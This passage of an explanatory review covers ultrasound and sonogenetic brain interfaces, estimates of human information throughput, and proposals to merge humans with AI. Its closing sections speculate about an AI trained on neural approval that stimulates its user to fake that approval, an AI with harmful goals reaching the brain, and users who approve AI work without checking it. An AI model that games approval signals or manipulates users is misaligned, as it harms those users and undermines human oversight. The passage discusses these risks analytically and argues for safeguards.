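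The team points out that two of the smells came from spots only 3.5 millimetres apart, less than the 5-millimetre wavelength. But telling two overlapping spots apart is easier than controlling them independently. In the equation *r* = *Bu*, their columns in *B* would be nearly the same, so stimulating one spot would always drive most of the other.

### Making chosen cells sensitive to ultrasound

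Sonogenetics avoids part of the focus problem by changing the neurons. Researchers use a virus to give selected cells the gene for a mechanically sensitive channel, so these cells respond to ultrasound too weak to affect their neighbours. According to *Genetic manipulation technologies for precise cellular control*, the method began with worms whose neurons received a channel called TRP-4.

The most relevant animal experiment is by Cadoni, Demené and colleagues (2023), in *Ectopic expression of a mechanosensitive channel confers spatiotemporal resolution to ultrasound stimulations*. They introduced the gene for a bacterial channel, MscL, into neurons in the visual cortex of rats, and about a third of the neurons in the treated area produced the channel. They opened the skull, which let them use 15-megahertz ultrasound with a focus only 0.28 millimetres wide.

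Neurons fired about 5 milliseconds after a 10-millisecond burst began, and some could follow 13 bursts per second, roughly the rate the team considers necessary for useful vision. When the researchers moved the beam by 0.4 millimetres, the active area moved too. Untreated rats showed no response, so hearing the device can't explain the response in treated rats.

The team then tested whether mice could perceive the stimulation. Thirsty mice learned over four days that a flash of light meant water was coming, and began to lick before it arrived. On the fifth day, the researchers replaced the light with ultrasound to the visual cortex. The 14 treated mice licked in time on 69% of trials, compared with 38% for nine untreated mice. Stronger ultrasound increased correct licks only in the treated mice. The treated mice also reacted sooner to ultrasound than to light, as expected if the signal skipped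 the eye. These results show that the mice detected an event, probably a visual one. Cadoni and colleagues note that researchers would need to test whether animals can distinguish shapes to show more than that.

The 15-megahertz focus was 3.75 millimetres long and had a volume of about 0.15 cubic millimetres. That volume of human cortex would contain some 2,400 neurons. If a third of them carried the channel, that would be about 800 neurons. This is comparable to a microelectrode's reach, without an electrode in the tissue.

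Through the intact skull, the focus would be as large as before, and every modified neuron inside it would respond together. Genetic targeting can limit the response to one type of cell, such as excitatory neurons, but the beam would still activate those cells throughout the focus, whichever tilt they prefer. A genetic switch like the one in Ramirez's mice could in principle let a wide beam reactivate only the neurons tagged during an earlier experience. But all the tagged neurons would respond to the same sound, so each patch of tissue could store only one such message.

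Mice can wear sonogenetic devices on their thin skulls. In an experiment described in *Wearable Ultrasound Devices for Therapeutic Applications*, stimulating the striatum raised the walking speed of mice with a form of Parkinson's disease from 0.6 to 1.7 millimetres per second. Human skulls are many times thicker, and *Sonogenetics for precision medicine*, a review, calls for tests of the channels in primates and for devices that can focus precisely through human bone. It also warns that ultrasound may activate natural channels in untreated cells, and that nobody has worked out how to turn images into patterns of ultrasound. *Bionic vision technologies* lists risks of the gene delivery itself, including immune reactions and uncertainty about how long the cells will keep producing the channel. Investors are still interested in such combinations, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026)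 describes a company that wants to combine biology, devices and AI.

### Ultrasound that reads

News about ultrasound interfaces often concerns a different technique, functional ultrasound imaging, which reads brain activity but does not make neurons fire. It sends sound into the brain and analyses the echoes from moving blood cells. Blood flow increases around active neurons over the following seconds, so the echoes show roughly where activity has risen.

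Ultrasound imaging works well with the skull open. In *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface*, two macaques used it to control movement in up to eight directions. A decoder trained on earlier sessions worked immediately on later days, even months afterwards. In people, researchers have decoded movements through a window in the skull. Yang and colleagues stress that such results don't carry over to intact bone. Without injected contrast agents, imaging through intact bone has only shown how blood vessels in 13 people responded to holding their breath. *Simulated transcranial ultrasound of human language cortex* (2026) estimated what might become possible by adding ultrasound-like noise to brain scans. Under simulated skull conditions, a decoder of heard speech stopped improving with more data, although it was still possible to verify whether a person had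 heard a particular passage.

Companies are now trying to read brain activity through the skull, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that one of them, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million to do so. By contrast, in *不用植入电极！这款国产脑机接口，对癫痫、抑郁症、“植物人”定制干预方案*, a report for Chinese state television, 帅, 褚 and 韩 (2026) use the term "brain–computer interface" for a treatment that writes "precise regulatory signals" into the brain. In a preliminary study, 13 of 24 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness improved, but the report mentions no comparison group. Even if the treatment works, it changes a patient's state and conveys no specific content.

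Reading can also get around the wavelength limit in a way that writing can't. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) shows fine blood vessels through an intact skull. The company injected tiny gas bubbles so sparsely that their echoes did not overlap. Each bubble appears as a blur about a wavelength wide, but a computer can locate the centre of the blur much more precisely, and millions of these positions combine into a sharp picture. Locating the centre of a stimulating beam doesn't make the beam any narrower, because its pressure is physically spread across the blur and acts on every neuron there.

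## Would more bandwidth solve the problem?

More bandwidth would help people who can't speak or move, and it could make artificial senses richer. But there is little evidence that it would let a healthy person exchange ideas with a computer many times faster, because eyes and ears already deliver far more information than people can use.

### The bandwidth argument

Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of faster links to the brain. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said Neuralink's long-term aim was to "improve the AI human symbiosis by increasing the bandwidth of the communication". If an AI communicates at terabits per second and a person at bits per second, he said, "it's like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a megabit per second in five years.

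The strongest version of the argument for more bandwidth begins with the effort of putting a thought into words. A speaker has to compress an idea into a few syllables and the listener has to rebuild it, with information lost at both ends. Musk thinks this compression takes up much of the brain's work. As AI systems get faster, people who can communicate only by speaking and typing will find it harder and harder to keep up. An implant could bypass the mouth and fingers.

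Musk claims that an implant would let people express themselves much faster (the outward claim) and take in information much faster (the inward claim). He said that people receiving such fast messages would need an implant too, because otherwise they could not "absorb the signals fast enough".

### How to measure throughput

Throughput is the information transmitted per second, in bits, after errors are accounted for. A choice among *N* equally likely options conveys log₂*N* bits if it always arrives correctly. If it arrives correctly with probability *P*, and the errors are spread evenly over the other options, it conveys

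*B* = log₂*N* + *P* log₂*P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

Throughput is *B* times the number of choices per second. In the fastest test by Beauchamp's group, a blind person saw 86 lines per minute and correctly reported whether they went up or down 87% of the time. With *N* = 2 and *P* = 0.87, *B* is 0.44 bits, which gives 0.6 bits per second. Without errors it would have been 1.4 bits per second, so getting 13% of the answers wrong reduced throughput by more than half.

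In most real tasks, some options are likelier than others. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, therefore use a more general formula:

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

*H*(*A*) is the entropy of a person's actions, −Σ*p* log₂*p*, which measures how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do next. *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the task and everything that came before. Differences that don't matter for the task, such as whether a typist holds a key down for 91 or 92 milliseconds, add equally to both terms and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

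### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, began with typing. An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or about 10 letters per second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's throughput is 10 bits per second. Meister explained to The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂1,000 is about 10.

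Slow fingers might be the limit, so the two researchers also looked at feats that separate taking in information from acting on it. One champion inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits.

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words per minute | 10 bits | 1 s | 10 |
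| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.7 s | 17.7 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 300 s | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | up to 3.3 bits | under 1 s | about 5 |

Zheng and Meister list higher rates for some activities: 39 bits per second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in half a second. Ten bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a precise limit.

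Part of the spread comes from how researchers count bits. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech, from recordings in 17 languages, includes much of the redundancy. At 1 bit per letter, a narrator speaking a comfortable 160 words per minute delivers only 13 bits per second. The figures for reading assume that the eyes take in 7 to 9 new letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds, which would mean 340 to 540 words per minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an average of 238 words per minute for non-fiction, or 20 bits per second.

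The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones of one eye have a capacity of 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion, which is a hundred million times the throughput of behaviour.

They found no convincing explanation for the gap. A lack of neurons seems unlikely, because a realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 of them. They did note that deliberate thought seems to go one step at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, and a guest at a party can follow only one conversation. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, but he called the reason they can't "a deep mystery".

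Zheng and Meister call the belief in a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". A person could do any of about 1,000 things in the next second, so it feels as if they could do them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. They recommend having a computer describe the scene to blind people in words, and having paralysed people who can speak give a robot a few voice commands.

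They also argue that eye implants have failed, because all recipients remained legally blind. That judgement is now out of date. In a trial published in 2025, a retinal implant called PRIMA helped most participants with macular degeneration read letters they could not read before.

### What do the critics say?

Neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a response. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, they accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

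In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, estimates the information rate of human movement. He divides the body into 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each and samples them 10 times per second. Describing posture then takes 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second.

This calculation gives the size of a description, not a throughput. It treats every joint group as moving independently and at random ten times per second, but real joints move together, and a walker's next posture is easy to predict. Angle acknowledges that the body's mechanics rule out many combinations. A shorter version of his argument, Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, nevertheless treats the 465 bits as a requirement for motor control and concludes that people limited to 10 bits per second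 could not make everyday movements. But a person can decide to walk to the door with very few bits and leave the details to practised reflexes. The true figure for movement is probably well above 10 bits per second, but nobody has measured it for the whole body.

People also perceive more than they can report. In 1960, the psychologist George Sperling showed people 12 letters for a twentieth of a second, and they could name only four or five. But if a tone sounded just afterwards to indicate which of three rows to report, they got about three of its four letters right, whichever row it was. They must have had about nine letters available, but the rest faded before they could name them. They therefore perceived about twice as many letters as they could report, which is far from enough to explain a factor of a hundred million.

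Angle's best objection is that a person can complete a task with very little information and still miss the experience. He imagines a carnival game in which players throw a basketball into the left hoop when they see a cat and into the right hoop when they see a dog. Each throw requires only one bit of information. A blind, paralysed player could hear "It's a cat", answer "Left" and let a robot throw the ball, but would miss everything that makes the game fun. Angle agrees that a spoken description is probably more useful to a blind person than 100 phosphenes, but adds that this is little comfort to someone who wants to see their children's faces again.

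This objection has merit even though Paradromics has a commercial interest in high data rates. It is a good reason to build detailed prostheses for sight, touch and movement, but it doesn't support the claim that people could think or converse with an AI much faster. Angle grants that, if Zheng and Meister's figures are right, more sensory input is unlikely to speed up thinking.

The claim that humans operate at 10 bits per second is too broad, but a limit of tens of bits per second holds up for language, memorising and deliberate choice. These activities matter most for exchanging ideas with an AI.

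### Could an implant get thoughts out faster?

The claim about getting information out of the brain is already partly true for people with paralysis. The man with ALS who speaks through his implant at 56 words per minute produces about 5 bits per second, nine times what he managed with a head-controlled mouse. He would need to speak nearly three times as fast to match a narrator.

His system also shows how much the meanings of "bandwidth" differ. It has 256 electrodes. If the equipment samples each one 30,000 times per second at 16 bits per sample, as is typical, the raw data rate is 123 million bits per second, while the language output is only about 5 bits per second.

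Recording more data than the output contains can still be useful. Angle compares the problem to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the plate contains only a few characters. More electrodes can make decoding more accurate and robust, and a poor signal can severely limit performance. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a headband device reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 for an ordinary mouse.

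Once decoding is good, better recordings help less and less. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the speed then depends on how quickly a person can form something to say and confirm that they meant it. A decoder that reaches deeper into the brain will also pick up words the person considered and rejected, or merely read. Someone has to choose among them, and if the user does it, that takes time.

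Healthy people can already speed up their output without surgery by dictating instead of typing. According to The New York Times, 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words per minute, or about 4 bits per second. Dictating at 160 words per minute could triple that rate. Musk's megabit per second would be more than 75,000 times as fast as dictation.

A faster stream of ideas might still exist in the brain. Jiang notes that the existing estimates come from people responding with their natural bodies, and considers the speed of any hidden stream an open question. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, but he also said that nobody knows why it exists. Because its cause is unknown, the limit could turn out to be avoidable. For now, the Rubik's cube and memory records are evidence against a fast hidden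 stream, because people take in information about as slowly as they give it out, even when they don't have to move quickly.

Musk makes two observations that weaken his own case. He expects people with faster links to become "far more verbose", just as programs grew when computers gained memory. If so, useful information would increase less than the data rate. He also notes that one well-chosen word can replace ten if the listener already knows the idea behind it. Xie and Alanwar similarly describe a word as an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. People can therefore convey more per bit by building up shared knowledge, even without a faster link.

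### Could an implant get information in faster?

Higher bandwidth into the brain is most tempting as a way to learn faster. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A typical American home connection, at 262 million bits per second, could transfer that much in about two minutes.

But sending data to a brain does not ensure that it learns them. The optic nerve has a million fibres. At 50 spikes per second per fibre and 2 bits per spike, it can carry about 100 million bits per second, less than half the capacity of the home connection but still ten million times the rate at which a person retains information. Showing someone a thousand pages per second does not make them learn faster, although the pages reach their eyes. Another route into the brain would help only if it bypassed whatever slows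 learning down.

Speeding up existing inputs also helps only up to a point. Musk often listens to recordings at double speed, which would raise a narrator's rate from 13 to about 27 bits per second. Speed readers can reach 700 words per minute, or about 60 bits per second, but they understand less of what they read, even though their eyes have capacity to spare.

Artificial touch is the best candidate for sending information into cortex through today's implants, because the sensations stay in place and people can grade their strength. Suppose a person can tell apart 8 locations on the hand and 4 levels of intensity at each. This gives 32 symbols, each carrying 5 bits. At two symbols per second, the channel would carry 10 bits per second without errors, or 5.3 if the person identified only 70% of the symbols correctly.

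Both figures are optimistic. In the experiments with lamps and keys, people took longer to respond when there were more lamps, and their throughput stayed at about 5 bits per second. At that rate, a five-bit symbol takes about a second to identify, though long practice might shorten this. A code based on intensity would also stop working if sensations faded and strong touches gradually came to feel like weak ones.

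Using the channel for ordinary text would lower the figure again. The 32 symbols are enough for the alphabet, and two letters per second make 24 words per minute. But each letter of English carries only about 1 bit, so the recipient would receive about 2 bits per second, not 10. To use the full capacity, the sender would have to compress the text so that every symbol was equally likely, and the recipient would have to decompress it in their head.

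The table compares these estimates with other ways of getting information into the brain. Its figures for English assume 1 bit per letter and five letters per word.

| Channel | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reading non-fiction | 238 words per minute | 20 |
| Listening to a narrator | 160 words per minute | 13 |
| Reading Braille, experienced reader | about 100 words per minute | 8 |
| Artificial touch, no errors (illustration) | 2 symbols per second | 10 |
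| Artificial touch, 70% correct (illustration) | 2 symbols per second | 5.3 |
| Artificial touch, spelling English (illustration) | 24 words per minute | 2 |
| Lines of phosphenes going up or down | 86 per minute | 0.6 |
| Magnetic pulses carrying "hola" and "ciao" | 2 bits per minute | 0.03 |

Experienced braille readers take in text more slowly through their fingertips than through their ears, even with an intact sense of touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres, as Xie and Alanwar report, and an estimate from the 1980s puts the whole sense of touch at a million bits per second. An implant with a few hundred electrodes would have to outperform natural touch to deliver text as fast as speech does.

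### When do more electrodes help?

An implant can also receive commands at a high data rate while conveying little information to the person. If a controller can set each of 100 electrodes to any of 99 currents, 100 times per second, it can send about 66,000 bits per second. If the person can tell only where the touch is and how strong it feels, they still receive just a few bits per second.

Doubling the 8 locations in the example to 16 would raise the channel from 10 to 12 bits per second if the person could tell all 16 apart, because each symbol would carry 6 bits instead of 5. If each new electrode feels the same as its neighbour, the person has to guess which of the two was active, and the throughput stays at 10 bits per second. If people can correctly identify which of two electrodes was active 60% of the time, choosing between them conveys only 0.03 bits, so it would take 34 such choices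 to convey as much as one that is always clear.

Using many electrodes at once could deliver much more information. With 1,000 points that a person could perceive separately, each on or off, a single pattern could carry 1,000 bits. The eye also sends many signals in parallel, and this added capacity is the best reason to want more channels in a visual prosthesis. But phosphenes from neighbouring electrodes often merge, so a person would perceive fewer separate points than there are electrodes.

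Musk thinks engineers can get around the limited number of electrodes by adjusting the electric field between them, so that 10,000 electrodes might act like a megapixel or more. Current steering can place phosphenes between electrodes, but 10,000 currents cannot set a million points independently. Sending 100 different patterns in quick succession would supply a million values, and at 0.7 milliseconds per pulse it would take only 70 milliseconds. But many neurons fall silent for longer than that after a single pulse, so they could not respond to every pattern.

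Angle suggests a way to reduce the bandwidth needed. Between the areas that receive raw sensory signals and those that make decisions, the brain may represent scenes in compressed form. Stimulating the areas that hold these representations might produce a rich experience with far less data. It would also be the most direct way to bypass the eyes and ears. But these areas probably lie further from the sensory maps that make stimulation predictable, and no one knows what pattern of current there would make a person see a face.

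## What do the limits imply for merging humans with AI?

A two-way merger would closely couple a human brain to an AI system through an interface that reads from the brain and writes to it. Its best-known advocates are Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing AI businesses and have each co-founded a brain-interface company. Both have argued that merging could help humans survive the arrival of smarter-than-human machines.

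### Who wants a merger, and why?

Musk started Neuralink in 2016. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, he said Neuralink's goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He said this would lead to "an AI that is better for humanity" (Washington Examiner, *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*). According to Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, he also wants people to keep pace with superintelligent systems that might one day go wrong.

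Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* uses the word more broadly. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He thought it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. He mainly argued that humans and AI will fight if both want to be the dominant species, so it is safer for them to become one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and feared that humans would otherwise create digital intelligence and then fade away.

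Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, Gabe Newell and others. In its launch statement, reproduced in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs*, the company promises to increase the bandwidth and brain coverage of interfaces "by several orders of magnitude" without placing implants in brain tissue. It wants to connect with neurons through molecules and to send and receive signals with ultrasound. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the founders say they will first try to read neural activity, using ultrasound and proteins that strengthen the signal. Co-founder Mikhail Shapiro says ultrasound could also change brain activity. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, expects the work to take many years.

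Others have promised much more. In 2019, a group led by Nuno Martins proposed sending tiny robots into the brain to connect it to a network of supercomputers. Martins told Medical Xpress (2019) that people could gain "instantaneous access to all cumulative human knowledge available in the cloud".

### Bostrom's objections

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that brain–computer interfaces were unlikely to make anyone superintelligent. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, his reasons were that implants carry health risks, the body's own channels are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. He also thought it infeasible to download knowledge from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

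As evidence of the health risks, Bostrom cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants had poorer verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory than a comparison group. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* replies that his dismissal "may be too hasty", because the risks could fall. The longest human trial of microstimulation has since found no serious adverse events, which partly supports this reply. But Bostrom also argued that healthy people would accept brain surgery only for a large benefit, and that they could get most of an implant's benefits from a computer outside the body.

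He also argued that sending more data into the brain would do little unless the parts that make sense of the data became faster too. Those parts include almost all of the brain, so the upgrade would amount to a "whole brain prosthesis", which is another name for artificial general intelligence and would work just as well outside the skull.

One reply is that a hybrid could still be best as long as people and machines are good at different things. Teams of a chess player and a chess program once beat both the best humans and the best programs. This supports working with computers, but the players used ordinary screens and keyboards, so it doesn't show that an implant would have helped.

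The lack of a common format matters less if software can learn each user's brain separately. Speech decoders already do this for reading, but nobody has comparable training data for writing.

### Four versions of the merger

Advocates use the word "merger" for several things, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Proposal | Main obstacle | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Faster output from brain to machine | Quality of recordings, then how fast people form thoughts | Engineering, then missing science |
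| Machine signals felt as a sense | Recruitment, safe charge and learning time | Engineering for simple signals, missing science for detailed ones |
| Direct import of knowledge or skills | Unknown code, including how synapses store knowledge | Missing science |
| AI that works like another region of cortex | Unknown code, then recruitment, safe charge and learning time | Missing science, with engineering far beyond today's |

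**Faster output** needs no stimulation, so it avoids all the difficulties of writing into cortex. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024, as Vance describes in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story. The implant reads his motor cortex so that he can move a cursor. Vance overstates this by writing that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the implant is a great improvement on the stick he used to hold in his mouth. A healthy person has less to gain, since dictation is nearly three times as fast as the best speech implant in daily use. Better electrodes might close that gap. Going far beyond the speed of speech would require a faster stream of thoughts to read, and nobody has found one.

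**A new or restored sense** already exists in a simple form. People feel touch on a robot hand's fingers, and monkeys have learned to find a hidden target using signals from eight electrodes. An AI could use the same method to send a few signals, such as a tap on the index finger that means "check this claim". Engineers still need to keep the sensation from fading, keep the electrodes working and give the user enough practice, but they can do this without knowing how the brain encodes information. However, a vibrating watch could deliver the same message. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Ethics of Using Brain Implants to Upgrade Yourself*, Anders Sandberg, who studies human enhancement, says the important question is what the "killer app" would be, and that for now it is replacing lost function. That is enough to justify an implant for blind people or people with no feeling in a hand. A more detailed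 sense, such as a picture with edges and surfaces, also requires knowing which neurons to activate.

**Importing knowledge**, such as the ability to speak French, would require the interface to change synapses in a way that nobody can specify. This is more than receiving facts through a learned code, which a screen can deliver faster. In the simple model of Hebbian learning, *E* electrodes can steer synaptic changes in *E*(*E* + 1)/2 independent directions. To match the 150 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of human cortex, *E* would have to be about 17,300, which is more than the number of neurons in that cube, so the experimenter would need to control practically every cell. This is a rough calculation, and learning a word surely doesn't require changing every synapse, but choosing the right few would take knowledge that neuroscience lacks. Ordinary learning makes such changes all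 the time, so no law of physics forbids them.

**Adding an AI as another region of cortex** is the most ambitious version and best fits the word "merger". The AI would have to receive half-formed thoughts from association cortex and return something the rest of the brain could use immediately.

The brain's left and right hemispheres are two large networks that share content through wiring alone. Some 200 million axons connect them, mostly through a thick bundle called the corpus callosum. Surgeons have cut this bundle in some people with severe epilepsy. If such a patient sees a spoon only on the left side of the visual field, the picture reaches the right hemisphere. The patient usually can't name the spoon, because speech depends mostly on the left hemisphere, but can often pick it out by touch with the left hand. In most people, then, the bundle carries enough information about an object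 for them to name it.

This suggests that nothing in principle prevents a machine from joining in. But the two hemispheres grew together and have exchanged signals since before birth. A thousand electrodes are also a much thinner connection than the one between hemispheres. Aleph estimates that they capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while thoughts are spread all over it. Software could do much of the adapting on the machine's side, an advantage that a hemisphere doesn't have. But to adapt, it would need feedback on whether each pattern it sent had meant anything to the person. At most sites in the default network, even milliamperes of current produce nothing that a person can report.

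### Faster commands without faster understanding

Suppose an implant could read from the brain as fast as a person can think, while writing into the brain stayed about as it is now. Its user could give an AI more instructions per hour and approve more of its actions, but would not understand those actions any better. To keep an AI under control, people have to notice when it does something wrong, and they would still have to do that by reading, listening and reasoning.

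A faster link between humans and AI might save little time, as a made-up example shows. An engineer asks an AI for a program. The engineer spends 4 minutes typing the request and reading the result, the AI takes 1 minute to write the program, and the engineer spends another 15 working out whether it is correct. An implant that made the exchange instantaneous would cut the total from 20 minutes to 16. An AI that worked ten times faster would cut it by less than a minute. Neither change would shorten the engineer's own thinking, which takes most of the time. The engineer could save 15 minutes by approving the program without checking it, and an implant that sped up approval would make that easier.

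Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that humans will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without a closer fusion with machines. The worry is reasonable, but keeping that grasp requires understanding, which current brain interfaces are worst at delivering. Better explanations, diagrams and tools for checking an AI's work would reach people through their eyes and ears, and anyone could use them without surgery.

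Timing is another difficulty. At the end of 2025, Musk promised "high-volume production" and fully automated surgery for 2026, according to Reuters' *Neuralink plans 'high-volume' brain implant production by 2026, Musk says* (2025). In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, its first pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. The company says it has worked with more than 30 participants so far, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. That is roughly one new participant a month since Arbaugh's operation.

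These implants all read from cortex. Nobody has yet received Blindsight, Neuralink's device for writing to it. In *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, zhangguanghua (2026) expects the first operation before the end of the year. Even then, the device would produce phosphenes, which are perceived spots of light, and these would not connect anyone's thoughts to an AI.

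AI has advanced much faster than implants. When Arbaugh had his operation in early 2024, the best systems were chatbots that could help with short programs. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company can release a new model every few months, whereas an implant trial takes years, partly because researchers must wait to see whether the tissue and electrodes hold up. Sandberg points out that upgrading an implant, unlike upgrading a phone, requires a trip to the hospital. The AI connected to an implant could improve without surgery, but the implant would age.

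If superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, a merger will come too late to protect anyone from it. If the AI takes several decades to arrive, there may be time. Some advocates expect advanced AI to solve the remaining problems of neuroscience, but people would then have to make that AI safe by other means before it helped them develop a merger.

### Would a merged AI stay on its user's side?

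An AI's goals come mainly from its training and instructions, so exchanging signals with a brain, even over a good two-way link, might not bring the interests of humans and AI together, although Musk and Altman both expect that it would. If the AI had harmful goals, the link would give it access to the person's brain.

Altman writes in his essay that he has "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do" and that he had become addicted to the internet. He takes this as a sign that the merge is under way. But this close connection with a machine also made him worse off, because the algorithms were optimized for the goals their creators had set.

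A reading channel could help with alignment by letting an AI detect a user's surprise, doubt or disapproval as it worked. Developers could train the AI on this feedback, and there would be more of it than people give by typing. The signal would have to be reliable, though, and people sometimes feel satisfied with a wrong answer. Adding a writing channel makes things worse, because an AI trained to increase a neural sign of approval could then do so by working better or by stimulating the user until the sign appeared. Unless developers prevented it, training would favour whichever was easier.

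It could also become unclear whose decisions the system was carrying out. OpenAI expects interfaces to benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. A decoder does this by combining the neural signal with a prior estimate of what the user is likely to want. Suppose that estimate makes "yes" nine times as likely as "no", and the signal then favours "no" by three to one. The combined odds are 9 × 1/3, or three to one for "yes", so the software would output "yes" even though the brain activity favoured "no". The noisier the recording, the more the output depends on the prior estimate. The man with ALS can see a wrong sentence and correct it, but someone whose thoughts went straight to an AI might not see the mistake before the AI acted on it.

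Even if each AI were perfectly aligned with its user, people would still have conflicts, and a merged person might use the added power to harm others. AI systems without a human partner would still exist, and they could act without waiting for a human to think. Competition could push people to merge even if they didn't want to. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors foresee people being willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

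Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than replace them. The Nation (2026) is sceptical, noting that until recently he had made clear that he did not expect humanity to exist in its current form for long. In the merger he described in 2017, today's humans would also give way to something else. Whether that counts as survival is a question about values that electrode experiments can't answer.

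### Outside influence on thought

A channel that could deliver rich content would also let someone else choose that content. The company that runs the interface, a government with power over the company, or a hacker could try to do so. A person who reads a false claim on a screen can reread it, look for its source and show it to a friend. No one else could see a false impression delivered straight to the cortex, and the person might not realize it came from outside. The research on false memories shows that people infer where a mental image came from and can get it wrong.

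Influencing someone takes less precision than giving them specific information, so even a poor writing channel could do it. Electrical stimulation of the brain has shifted monkeys' judgements of motion and given two people a strong feeling of determination, and ultrasound has affected how people learned from rewards. Similar methods might make someone a little more willing to buy, agree or keep scrolling long before an interface could convey a proof to them.

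Our ignorance of the neural code only partly protects users from manipulation. An engineer needs a pattern that stands for a closed bridge to send that idea, but software could get a user to spend more money by trying thousands of stimuli, recording what the user did after each one and keeping those that worked, without anyone understanding why they did. This is speculation about a future device, since no published experiment has changed people's purchases or opinions in this way. The process would be slow if each trial took hours, and the user might notice something odd. But recommendation algorithms already work by trial and error, and a two-way interface would give them a more direct signal and another way to influence the user.

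Some protections are simple enough to build in from the start. The implant could limit where and how strongly it stimulates, in a way that no software update could override. It could also keep a record of every pulse for the user's doctor to inspect, and have a switch that turns off writing while reading continues. For a speech implant, the safest design leaves out stimulation.

### Could AI speed things up?

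The best reply to the pace argument is that AI could also speed up neuroscience. OpenAI plans to work with Merge Labs on "scientific foundation models", large AI systems trained on scientific data, and expects AI to accelerate bioengineering, neuroscience and device design. This work has no published results yet. There is better evidence that AI can choose currents that bring brain activity closer to a target pattern, as it did in one blind participant.

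AI can analyse recordings, design proteins and pick the most informative next experiment, but it still needs data on what people experience, which are slow to collect. A participant who answers a yes-or-no question about a stimulus every five seconds provides at most 720 bits an hour. A thousand participants doing this for an hour a day would provide up to 263 million bits a year, which might be enough to train a useful model. If Neuralink produced implants that write to the cortex in high volume, the data could become a real advantage. But much of what the model learned from one person would not apply to another, and AI can't shorten the years it takes to see whether an implant stays safe.

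### Genes, grafts and nanoparticles

Metal electrodes may be the wrong tool. Sumner Norman of Merge Labs says ultrasound can image most or all of the brain at a resolution of 0.1 millimetres. A cube that wide holds only about 16 neurons at the density of the human temporal sample. But ultrasound with a wavelength of 0.1 millimetres has a frequency of about 15 megahertz, and bone blocks almost all of it. Core Memory suggests that a first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, which would mean opening the skull.

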